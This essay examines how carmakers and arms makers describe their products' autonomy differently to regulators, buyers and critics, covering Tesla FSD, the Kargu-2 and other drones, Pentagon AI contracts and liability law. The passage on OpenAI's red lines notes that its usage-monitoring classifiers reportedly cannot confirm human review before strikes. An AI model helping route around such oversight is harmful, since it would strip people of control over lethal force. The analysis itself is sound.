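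Tesla's case has merit. Passengers must accept terms of service before they book, and the app tells them that a Level 2 system will be in use. Tesla supports requiring this notice and driver training, and says that drivers should drive manually if a passenger asks. The statute excludes driver assistance. Anyone who breaks California's general law on false advertising already risks six months in jail and a $2,500 fine. Waymo and Uber also have a commercial interest in burdening a competitor.

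Some of the reports would reveal little about autonomy anyway, since they cover matters such as wheelchair access and environmental impact. Even the stoppage figures are hard to interpret, because Waymo has told the commission that it can't always tell whether a stopped car needed the remote help it received. Tesla's list of the reports' contents doesn't include how often the driver takes over, which is the most useful number for a Level 2 service.

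Tesla also warned that reporting duties could discourage companies from using driver assistance that saves lives. It says drivers are seven times less likely to have an accident with FSD engaged, but that figure comes from its own safety report, and the company has an interest in the result.

Existing law gives little protection to someone who sees a misleading name today, because the DMV's case against Tesla's advertisements took more than four years. Tesla told the commission that passengers needed no further protection because the DMV could act against misleading car advertisements. Its complaint against the DMV, which bears the same date, asks a court to overturn the agency's action against Tesla's own advertisements. Tesla could consistently believe that the law is adequate and that the agency misapplied it. The notice in the app also gives limited protection, because it reaches only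 passengers. Investors and people who share the road with these cars may know nothing about the service except its name.

In September 2026 Matthew Baker, the CPUC commissioner in charge of the proceeding, issued a proposed decision on its first part. A proposed decision has no legal force until the commissioners vote to adopt it.

### Where unsupervised driving stands

If Musk's forecasts come true, Tesla will eventually have to change how it describes itself to regulators. Musk said in December 2025 that unsupervised driving was "pretty much solved". Three months later, the Austin service had roughly 42 cars, almost all under human supervision, and Tesla had not applied to the commission for a permit to carry passengers autonomously in California, EVXL reported. By August 2026, Musk sounded noticeably more cautious about robotaxis, according to *Tesla's driverless ambitions get regulatory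 reality check* (Huang, 2026). In October, Tesla was still selling American drivers "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

If Tesla moved its system above Level 2, it would face the kind of regulation that Waymo does. In November 2026, after recent incidents, the DMV called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from California's freeways (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The DMV had that power because Waymo's cars operate under its autonomous-vehicle permit. A Level 2 car needs no such permit, and a Tesla owner can still use FSD on the same roads.

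### A different name in Europe

German officials got Tesla to drop the name much faster than California's did. Tesla wanted approval to offer FSD throughout the European Union, and Germany's support would help. On October 6, 2026, the German transport ministry announced that the minister, Steffen Bilger, had settled the technical and liability questions with Tesla and would push for approval. The ministry also wanted Tesla to drop the name "Full Self-Driving". It said Tesla had offered "Tesla Assisted Driving" instead, to make clear that drivers remain fully responsible, according to Nedelea in *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*.

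Moon (2026) reported in *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is now called Assisted Driving in Europe* that the new name was on Tesla's European websites within days. TechRadar's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is dead in the UK and Europe* adds that the change applies in Britain too. According to Schock (2026), in *Tesla nennt FSD in Europa jetzt „Assisted Driving“*, nobody has confirmed any change to the software, and the American name stayed the same. Schock expected an EU vote in December at the earliest. The system was already available in eight European countries.

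Tesla could evidently describe its product accurately in two words when it needed a regulator's goodwill. In California, the DMV had to prove a violation after years of sales, and Tesla kept earning money under the old name in the meantime. In Germany, Tesla had to wait for the regulator. This difference in timing probably explains the two descriptions better than any difference in how the two countries viewed the name, since both considered it misleading.

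### Other makers and other rules

Other companies stretch the scale less. Suppliers such as Mobileye, and some car makers, advertise "Level 2+" systems, which typically allow hands-free driving on motorways or follow a route through a city. SAE's scale has no such level. The plus sign conveys a real difference in capability, because Level 2 includes both basic lane-keeping systems and systems that can manage most of a commute. But readers may take it for a step towards Level 3. Drivers of Level 2+ cars have the same duty to watch the road as other Level 2 drivers, and may find this harder to do when the system rarely makes a mistake.

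China restricted the vocabulary directly. In March 2025, three people died in a crash involving a Xiaomi SU7 whose driver-assistance system had been on shortly before the impact. The following month, Reuters reported, the industry ministry told about 60 representatives of car makers and suppliers that they could no longer use terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" to advertise driver assistance. A ban on words is quick to enforce because officials don't have to prove that anyone was misled, but companies can look for new words that give the same impression. The ban also doesn't help people who bought their cars earlier. A Beijing court held its first hearing in a consumer lawsuit over FSD in 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faceing China Lawsuit Over FSD Feature* (2026).

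Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates two marketing offences. The first is using certain terms, specified in regulations by ministers, to market a vehicle that the government has not authorised as self-driving. The second is marketing a vehicle in a way that is likely to confuse users about whether it can drive itself safely and legally. Because the marketing only has to be likely to confuse users, a company could not defend itself by arguing, as Tesla did in California, that the authorities had failed to find confused customers.

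The reserved terms also affect a company's incentives. If "self-driving" is on the list, a company can use it in advertisements only if the vehicle is authorised, and authorisation brings legal duties. A company that tells the regulator its car only assists the driver has to tell buyers the same thing, much as if the developer in the earlier two-audience example had to issue one public statement. But the offences cover only marketing to people in Great Britain who use vehicles or might use them, so a chief executive could probably still promise investors full autonomy by the end of the year.

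## Weapons sold as autonomous and defended as human-controlled

Arms makers also describe the same product in two ways, and outsiders are less able to check their claims than California's DMV was to check Tesla's. The DMV could ask for a road demonstration, but hardly anyone outside an army sees how a weapon finds its targets in combat.

Armies want autonomy partly because an enemy can jam the radio link that carries video to a drone's remote pilot. Many analysts considered this link the weak point of drones at the time, according to *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine*, a 2022 commentary by Gregory Allen of CSIS, a Washington think tank. Buyers will also pay for drones that don't each need their own pilot, because an army could then fly more drones than it has pilots. In early 2026 the Pentagon launched a $100 million prize challenge for autonomous drone swarms that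 respond to voice commands, as Transformer reported in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*.

Other audiences want to hear that a person decides to fire. Foreign governments can cut off an exporter's supplies if they dislike how its customers use its weapons. In April 2021 Canada blocked exports of drone components to Turkey, partly because of evidence that Canadian parts had been used in the Nagorno-Karabakh war, according to The Standard's *Robot wars may have started*. Canada was not objecting to autonomy, but the ban shows that a drone exporter can lose access to parts when its weapons become controversial.

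Lawyers disagree about whether the law of war requires a human decision at the moment of attack. Hitoshi Nasu, a law professor, argues in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that it does not. Commanders must distinguish soldiers from civilians and spare anyone wounded or surrendering. In Nasu's view, they can meet the first duty by sending an unsupervised drone only where they expect no civilians, though sparing the wounded is harder because a camera may not recognise them. Gerald Mako reads the law more strictly in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), and argues that fast data processing cannot replace human judgment about an attack. A company avoids this dispute if it says that a person always makes the decision.

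### The Kargu-2 in Libya

STM, a Turkish state-owned company, makes the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. It is a loitering munition, a weapon that can wait in the air over an area before it attacks.

STM at first advertised the Kargu drone's independence. After one test it announced that the drone could recognise and strike targets in complex and crowded areas, according to Shephard Media's *STM’s Kargu passes precision strike test*. In 2021 the company said that "machine learning algorithms embedded on the platform" let the drone respond to fixed or moving targets, such as vehicles and people. The Verge quoted this wording in an article reprinted in Rešlová's teaching case, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The Standard also reported that STM claimed the drone could select targets by itself in a "fire and forget" mode.

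In March 2021, a panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported to the UN Security Council (2021) on an offensive that Libya's UN-backed government had announced a year earlier against the forces of Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that Haftar's retreating troops and supply convoys were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". It said the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator, and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

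Within three months, headlines announced that killer robots might have hunted people for the first time, but the panel had claimed less than that. It used the word "or" when listing the weapons, so it is unclear which one hit whom. It described how the drones were programmed but did not state that any particular attack took place with the link off, and it did not attribute any death to a Kargu-2. The Verge took the phrase "significant casualties" to refer to Haftar's forces, but in the UN text it follows a sentence about their Pantsir missile systems and seems to describe losses of those systems. The often repeated date of March 2020 is also uncertain. It is when the offensive started, and the panel's table of embargo violations lists May 27 as the date the panel identified the Kargu-2 in Libya.

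The panel also gave no source for its sentence about programming. An earlier footnote on the military situation lists confidential military sources, UN reporting and social media. Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* points out that the panel's experts worked mostly remotely because of the war and the pandemic. It also questions whether anyone without equipment to intercept the drones' radio signals could establish that they flew autonomously. The panel did not need to know whether they did, because Turkey had violated the embargo by sending the drones, whatever mode they flew in.

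Turkey and STM then denied that the drones had chosen their own targets. STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said that an operator has to press a button and can cancel the attack before the drone strikes, according to EurAsian Times, which cited Nikkei Asia. İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, said there was "no possibility" of an autonomous attack because Turkish forces had a clear procedure for giving the final order. But he conceded, in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, "Technologically, we can put this capability on the field." Demir was denying that Turkey used the capability, so his denial is compatible with STM's advertising.

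The denials differ on navigation. Demir said that people also control the flight to the target. In Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021), Turkish military sources confirmed that the Kargu-2 had been used in Libya several times and said that it flew to the target area autonomously, after which operators on the ground decided whether to strike. STM advertises "fully autonomous navigation". Demir may have meant only that people choose the destination, but going by STM's description, his wording understates the drone's autonomy.

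The evidence therefore shows that Kargu-2s were in Libya, and STM's claims and Demir's concession make it likely that some version could attack without an operator, but there is no proof that one did. Zachary Kallenborn, a drone researcher, made the same distinction in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021), saying that nobody knew whether the weapon had attacked people autonomously but "we know the weapon can". The evidence for that capability comes largely from the manufacturer. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, judged that the drones could probably pick out moving objects on video but not prioritize targets or apply the laws of war.

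STM has since changed its wording and now states on its product page, *KARGU*, that the operator carries out the whole strike, which it calls the "Man-in-the-Loop principle". It is unclear when STM added this statement or whether the UN report prompted it. On the same page, STM advertises a swarm that recognises objects, shares tasks and maintains "target prioritization" across the group. STM repeats the statement about the operator in an undated brochure, *Tactical Mini UAV Systems*. A few pages later, it advertises software that lets drones carry out missions without radio contact, and swarms that can "learn, decide".

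These claims can all be true if the operator picks the target before the link fails, or if the swarm only searches and a person orders each attack. STM doesn't say which is the case. Because it claims autonomy for navigation and searching but human control for the strike, one public statement can appeal to both buyers and critics, so having to address both does little to restrain its claims.

Selling the Kargu as autonomous while defending it as human-controlled has not hurt sales. Army Recognition's *Turkish company STM exports first Kargu kamikaze drone* says STM's general manager reported considerable international interest in an armour-piercing version in 2025. The article lists both AI target recognition and full operator control among the drone's features. STM later sold the Kargu to a European NATO country for the first time, and Yaylali's *STM secures first European export of Kargu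 and Alpagu loitering munitions* describes the sale as part of an "autonomous systems project".

### A Korean sentry gun and a Russian drone

Conflicting accounts of a weapon's autonomy predate the Kargu-2. In 2006 Samsung Techwin unveiled the SGR-A1, a sentry robot for South Korea's border with the North. It had a machine gun, cameras, and software to detect people. The following year, the magazine IEEE Spectrum quoted a Samsung engineer who said that a person should make the final decision to shoot, but also reported that the robot had an automatic mode in which it could make that decision itself. In 2010 a company spokesman told the newspaper Stars and Stripes that the robots could watch for intruders automatically but could not fire automatically.

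Samsung may have removed or locked the automatic mode before the army tested the guns. The spokesman may also have meant that the army's rules forbade automatic fire. A visitor to the border could not have known which was true, because a soldier would have been at the controls in each case.

The SGR-A1 also shows how little capability an autonomous weapon may need. Nobody is supposed to walk through the demilitarised zone, so a gun there could treat every person it detected as an intruder. The same gun in a town would have to tell soldiers from civilians.

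Outsiders overstated the autonomy of the KUB-BLA more than its maker did. The KUB-BLA is a small Russian drone, made by a subsidiary of Kalashnikov, that crashes into its target. In March 2022 WIRED reported that the manufacturer claimed the drone could identify targets using AI. WIRED added that it was unclear whether Russia had used the drone that way in Ukraine, but other outlets repeated the story without that caveat.

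Allen traced the claim to two Kalashnikov press releases. One described AI image recognition for drones sold to farms and industry and never mentioned the KUB-BLA. The other announced the KUB-BLA in 2019 and said its target coordinates were either entered by hand or taken from the "payload targeting image". Readers assumed this phrase meant AI. Allen thinks it more likely meant that an operator watches the drone's video and picks a target from it. A Russian executive had compared the KUB-BLA to the Israeli Orbiter 1K, which works that way.

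Allen also treats Kalashnikov's failure to mention AI targeting as evidence that the KUB-BLA lacked it. The company promoted the drone heavily and had talked openly about wanting AI weapons, so it would hardly have kept quiet about such a feature. That is a good inference about a company that mostly wants to impress buyers, but it would be weaker for STM after 2021, when STM had reason to play down the same feature. Kalashnikov did advertise another drone, the Lancet, as "capable of autonomously finding and hitting a target". Russia had used the Lancet in Syria, but under remote control. As with the Kargu-2, the advertisement described what the drone could supposedly do, and the army had chosen to use it differently.

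### The "Terminator mode" report from Ukraine

A Small Wars Journal headline in August 2026 about autonomous drones killing in Ukraine may have led readers to think the deaths were recent. They supposedly occurred in a mid-2024 test, which New Scientist first reported on June 10, 2026. The claim comes from one person, Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy.

According to Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian military unit sent ten quadcopters three to five kilometres to a section of the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. There they switched to what he called "Terminator mode", searched for targets and attacked whatever they found. They sent back no video. The unit later flew piloted drones over the area and found, he said, "a couple of soldiers, one truck" (Tom's Hardware, *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, 2026).

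Glavnoe's *No operator and no communication* adds that Kokhanovskyy was not at the test, so the account is secondhand. The unit also inferred the result afterwards, and other weapons on that part of the front could have killed the same soldiers. Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Tom's Hardware calls the account the most compelling evidence yet that a machine has killed people at its own discretion. It is more explicit than the evidence from Libya, because someone close to the developers says that it happened, but there is no log, video or eyewitness to confirm the claim.

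Kokhanovskyy's motives don't show whether his account is true either. He is less likely to have made it up because admitting to something that Ukraine's rules forbid could embarrass his government. But he sells drone technology, and being first brings prestige in his industry, as it does in AI. He also wants Ukraine to relax its rules and is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that would need people only for the last step, as Small Wars Journal reported separately.

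Kokhanovskyy said the military never used the mode more widely. One academic New Scientist consulted took the test as a sign that drones fight better with people in the loop. Commanders may also have stopped because of the rules.

The evidence is better for a more limited kind of autonomy. Ukraine uses the Bumblebee, a drone from companies led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Transformer reports that once a person has selected a target, the Bumblebee can complete the attack alone, including the final dive. That makes jamming less useful at the end of a flight, when a remote pilot is most likely to lose the link. Small Wars Journal describes Ukraine's ban as covering AI in the final stage of an attack, which the Bumblebee would break whenever it completed an attack alone. Tom's Hardware describes a ban on fully autonomous targeting of people at that stage, which fits Ukraine's practice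 better.

### Why an inspection may settle nothing

"The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually," Kallenborn told The Verge. Switching between the two modes may only require changing a single setting. UNIDIR warns that even inspecting the inside of a weapon will not always reveal what it can do. It also considers contractors' boasts about AI to be often no more credible than governments' denials that their weapons act autonomously.

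A camera and a processor able to recognise vehicles do not show that a crashed drone chose its own target, because a supervised drone needs the same parts to keep following a target that its operator has picked. If the memory has survived, investigators might find software that can choose targets, but they would still need a record of the settings on that flight. The next drone off the same production line may run a different version of the software. Mako points out that an army can update a weapon's software and change what it does within a week, whereas armies wrote their procurement rules for hardware that stays the same for years.

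Observers can't reliably tell whether a drone is autonomous by listening for radio signals. Imagine 1,000 drone attacks, of which 50 are unsupervised and never use a radio link. In the other 950, an operator picks the target, but jamming cuts the link before impact in 40% of cases, or 380. Of the 430 attacks with no signal at impact, only 50, or about 12%, are unsupervised. These numbers are invented, but whenever jamming is heavy, radio silence is weak evidence of autonomy. A working link is also weak evidence of human control, because the drone might only be using it to send back pictures.

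The best evidence would be a record of who approved which target and when, tied to the software version on the drone. The army that carried out the attack holds that record, if it exists. An unsupervised drone may leave no operator's log or video, which Mako thinks will make unlawful attacks easier to deny. It also means an army falsely accused of using autonomous weapons would have trouble disproving the accusation unless it had kept records of its supervised flights and was willing to release them.

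### What counts as selecting a target

Claims about weapons also depend on who defines autonomy. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A weapon meets this definition even if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

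Many weapons that seem to act alone still rely on a person to choose the target. A soldier who fires a Javelin missile can take cover while it steers itself to a tank, but the soldier chose the tank. Allen points out that such "fire and forget" weapons have been in use for decades and do not count as autonomous. The UN panel's phrase about Libya was "fire, forget and find", and the ability to find its own targets would make the Kargu-2 an autonomous weapon.

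| Weapon, as described | What the person chooses | Autonomous under the US definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Javelin missile | The target | No |
| Bumblebee drone | The target | No |
| Kargu-2, according to STM's current page | The target, and carries out the strike | No |
| Kargu-2, according to the UN panel | The programming before launch | Yes, if it found its own targets |
| Harpy, an Israeli drone that seeks out radars | The area to search | Yes |
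| Ukrainian quadcopters, according to Kokhanovskyy | The section of the front | Yes |

The Harpy dates from the 1980s and homes in on radar signals without modern AI, yet its maker calls it "an autonomous weapon for all weather". The Bumblebee uses AI but leaves the choice of target to a person. "AI-powered" and "autonomous" are therefore separate claims, and the reports about the KUB-BLA were wrong partly because their writers inferred that it was autonomous from the claim that it used AI.

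The hard cases depend on the meaning of the word "select". Suppose a soldier marks a square kilometre on a map, tells a drone to attack armoured vehicles there and then loses contact with it. The manufacturer could argue that the soldier selected a specific group of targets, so the drone is only semi-autonomous. A critic would reply that the drone selected each vehicle.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would side with the critic. In a 2021 statement that Rešlová reprints, it said that an autonomous weapon is triggered when something in its surroundings matches its "target profile", a generalised description of a type of target, so the user does not choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. This definition makes the drone easier to classify, but it is so broad that it arguably covers land mines, as The Verge noted of a similar definition.

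An American developer has a practical reason to prefer the narrower reading. The directive requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before the armed forces field it, but it exempts semi-autonomous weapons and some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks. A developer can avoid this review by describing its weapon as one whose operator selects the targets, so it has an incentive to understate autonomy to the Pentagon's reviewers while advertising it to the commanders who want the weapon. The directive also requires new tests when software changes, so a developer could not lawfully get an exemption for a supervised version and then quietly add target selection. These rules bind only the United States, and outsiders cannot see whether the Pentagon has followed them.

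The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander who decides where and when to release a swarm might satisfy that, because the directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot. Mako wants the Pentagon to state when its forces may take people out of the loop, especially where jamming makes supervision difficult.

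### The dispute over red lines

That vague standard became important in early 2026, when two AI companies tried to limit what the Pentagon could do with their models. Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted access, and Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, directed it to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. One of OpenAI's red lines was "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems".

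OpenAI said it would enforce this by keeping its models in data centres and off the weapons themselves. The reasoning is that a weapon that makes its own decisions in battle needs a model on board, because an enemy could cut its connection to a data centre. Transformer describes two objections. The first is that drones can stay connected to data centres through networks that pass signals from one machine to the next, so the boundary between a model in a data centre and one on a weapon is not sharp. The second is that a model in a data centre could find, rank and assign targets while a cheap computer on the drone handles the last few seconds. OpenAI's technology would then have contributed to most of the decisions that led to the killing without being on the weapon.

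OpenAI also promised human control "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires" it. Since the directive requires only an appropriate level of human judgment, this promise allows whatever the Pentagon considers appropriate. The company planned to monitor compliance with classifiers, programs that track how people use its models. A source familiar with the negotiations told The Verge that the classifiers could not confirm whether a person had reviewed a target before a strike. If so, OpenAI would have the same verification problem as a foreign inspector, even though its own model was involved.

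Anthropic did not refuse all weapons work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said frontier AI was "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", but that such weapons might prove critical to national defence. He offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, and Anthropic reportedly submitted a pitch to the contest for voice-controlled swarms.

A promise to avoid "fully autonomous" weapons is a weak limit. A company could keep it while software chose every target and a person approved the choices without scrutinizing them.

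### The UN talks after November 2026

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. In October 2026, the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed negotiations to produce a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). Seven countries had wanted a draft in 2027. On October 29, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution supporting international controls. In November, while the treaty's members were meeting in Geneva, the ICRC again urged states to preserve human control over the use of force (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026).

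The members agreed on November 21 to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draft a text, The Science Diplomat reported that month. They did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. Ziegler (2026) stresses in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. For now, no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and makers and armies can keep using their own definitions.

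The experts could write rules that depend less on those definitions. In 2021 the ICRC proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects, and limiting where, for how long and against which targets armies may use the rest. Outsiders would still struggle to prove that nobody supervised a particular drone, but they can often establish that an attack took place in a city or that a drone carried a warhead made to kill people. A government that broke those limits would therefore find it harder to defend itself by claiming that an operator had pressed the button.

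## How liability moves the claim up or down

Liability, the legal duty to answer for harm, can reward developers of weapons, cars and AI agents for understating or overstating autonomy. A developer that understates it can blame the person who was supposed to be supervising. An arms maker that emphasizes the operator's button, for example, is also implying that the operator should answer for the strike. A developer can instead overstate autonomy and blame the machine, as if its independence separated the company from the harm. Lawyers often make these arguments only after someone has been hurt, and the arguments may contradict what the sales team said earlier.

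### Blaming the supervisor

In her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure, and so protect the technology, despite having had limited control over what it did. She named this after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots stalled the plane. Much of the public discussion blamed the pilots, although years of automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

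An operator in this position may be partly at fault. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona while its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking away from the road. Federal investigators blamed her inattention but also criticised Uber's safety practices. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Uber had assigned her to monitor a car that rarely required intervention, a task people do badly.

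### Benavides v. Tesla

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes a crash on April 25, 2019, when George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on, a few miles from his home in Key Largo, Florida. McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph, overriding Autopilot's 45 mph limit for that kind of road. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured. The car had detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it neither braked nor warned McGee about them.

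Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, whose own statements supported its argument. He told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking, and later testified that he knew it was his job to watch for stop signs. Tesla had won an earlier trial by blaming the driver, but this was the first such case in which the victims were bystanders, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

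In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) reports that the jury valued the harm at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's 33% share of that $129 million was about $42.6 million. The jury also imposed $200 million in punitive damages on Tesla alone, which brought Tesla's total to about $243 million.

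The result depended heavily on who was suing. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that if McGee had sued Tesla over his own injuries and the jury had divided the fault in the same way, he would have collected nothing in most states. Calling a system supervised therefore still protects a developer well against claims by its own customers, but less well against claims by bystanders, who never agreed to supervise it.

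#### Advertising as evidence

Tesla argued before the trial that it had no duty to warn that distracted driving is dangerous, because everyone knows it. Judge Beth Bloom thought the question was instead whether an average consumer would know that it was dangerous to rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision. Tesla's own publicity was evidence that many would not.

Before McGee bought the car, a Tesla commercial had said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Musk had said in a 2017 talk that in about two years owners would be able to sleep while their cars drove. He had also called cars with Autopilot safer than human drivers. Tesla's own surveys showed that a significant number of consumers thought the name Autopilot meant the car could drive itself.

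There was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial or heard Musk's statements, and he didn't think Musk had influenced his purchase. That didn't matter for this question, because the test was what an ordinary person would expect. McGee's own beliefs mattered to a separate argument, that he already knew the risk. A driver can sincerely agree to supervise and still have been led to think that supervision hardly matters. McGee accepted that he was responsible for the car but thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. Judge Bloom compared him to a ship's captain who answers for the voyage but trusts the first mate to steer.

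Tesla's warnings didn't settle the matter either. The owner's manual restricted Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, to highways and limited-access roads, but McGee could switch it on elsewhere. He had never read the manual, and an expert for the victims said Tesla had made it hard to find on the car's screen. The display messages told him to keep his hands on the wheel but not that he could be killed if he didn't. In three months the car had also recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. McGee often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and continuing to use Autopilot. Tesla had the record of this but did not significantly restrict his use.

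Advertising had less effect on other parts of the case. Judge Bloom dismissed the claim that Tesla had negligently misrepresented its product, because the victims had not relied on anything Tesla said. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) reported that she had also refused to let the jury use Musk's statements to justify punitive damages, since McGee had never heard them. Nobody can tell how much the advertising influenced the verdict. Marquette University Law School thinks the jury accepted the victims' arguments that Autopilot's design let it work on roads it wasn't made for and did too little to keep drivers attentive.

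Tesla also argued that the trial should never have included Musk's predictions about future cars, and that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash. The second argument is a strong answer to the complaint that the car should have braked for a vehicle parked off the road. It's weaker against the complaint about where Autopilot worked, because one of the victims' experts said Tesla already had the technology to restrict that. But even the victims' experts admitted that McGee might have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot.

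Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), and Tesla appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or cap the punitive award at three times compensatory damages, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reported. With the cap, Tesla would owe about $170 million.

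In California, advertising has posed a more direct legal risk. A driver died in 2023 when a Model S with Autopilot on hit a fire engine, and his family sued. In May 2025 a federal judge let the family proceed with a fraudulent misrepresentation claim based on the name "Autopilot" and Musk's statements, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). Tesla settled confidentially before a jury heard the case.

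### Blaming the machine

The law sometimes releases one person from blame because another person freely did something unforeseeable that caused the harm. A developer could seek the same release by describing its AI as that other person. If this succeeded, the victim would have nobody to sue, because software isn't a legal person and owns nothing.

The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt needed to fly to a grandmother's funeral. The airline's chatbot said that Moffatt could book at full price and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada refused the discount because its policy required passengers to apply before they flew.

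Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot*, quotes the tribunal: "In effect, Air Canada suggests the chatbot is a separate legal entity". The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. Air Canada had to pay Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees.

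The words "in effect" matter because the airline may never have made that argument in those terms. The law firm Lenczner Slaght (2024) describes Air Canada's main defence as a claim that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. An employee represented the airline, and apparently nobody gave evidence about how the chatbot worked. Later accounts left out those words, including a news story that California legislators relied on, which attributed the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline itself.

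Air Canada disclaimed responsibility for what its chatbot had said, and also argued that Moffatt should have checked the answer by following the chatbot's link to the correct policy. The airline could make both arguments without having advertised the chatbot as autonomous.

### California's AB 316

California ruled out AI autonomy as a defence before any defendant had won with it. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed someone from arguing "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The rule applies at every level of autonomy, so a court doesn't have to work out how independent the system was.

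Defendants can still present evidence that the AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another person or company was partly at fault. The law firm Baker Botts stresses in *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* that the statute does not make companies liable for all harm from AI. But it applies to the whole supply chain, from the developer of the underlying model to a business that bought the finished tool and has little idea how it works.

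The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed an early version of AB 316. They accepted that defendants shouldn't escape liability by saying that an AI had acted autonomously, but feared that judges might exclude any evidence about how the AI had behaved, including evidence that showed who was at fault. The California Senate Judiciary Committee replied in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) that defendants could still present relevant evidence. The legislature later wrote the defences that remained available into the bill. The Children's Advocacy Institute, which co-sponsored the bill, told the governor in its *Request for Signature* (2025) that Senate amendments had removed the opposition. It compared the barred argument to a negligent owner blaming a dangerous dog for biting someone.

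The objection was reasonable and the amendment mostly answers it, but the law may change less than its supporters hoped. The committee knew of no defendant who had won with the argument that AB 316 forbids. The law also still permits a similar argument, that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. And because defendants can still point to the fault of "any other person", AB 316 leaves the moral crumple zone intact. If a coding agent deletes a customer's records, its developer can still blame the engineer who clicked "approve", though not the agent itself.

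### When the claim decides who pays

In *Benavides*, Tesla's description of its product was one piece of evidence among many. Some newer rules give the description more direct legal consequences.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires each car that the government authorises as self-driving to have a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, that is responsible for how the car drives itself. The person in the driver's seat generally can't be prosecuted for how the car drives while the feature is on, but must take over when the car issues a valid request to do so. If the car injures someone while driving itself, a 2018 law makes the insurer pay the victim first and lets it recover the money from whoever was at fault, which may be the manufacturer.

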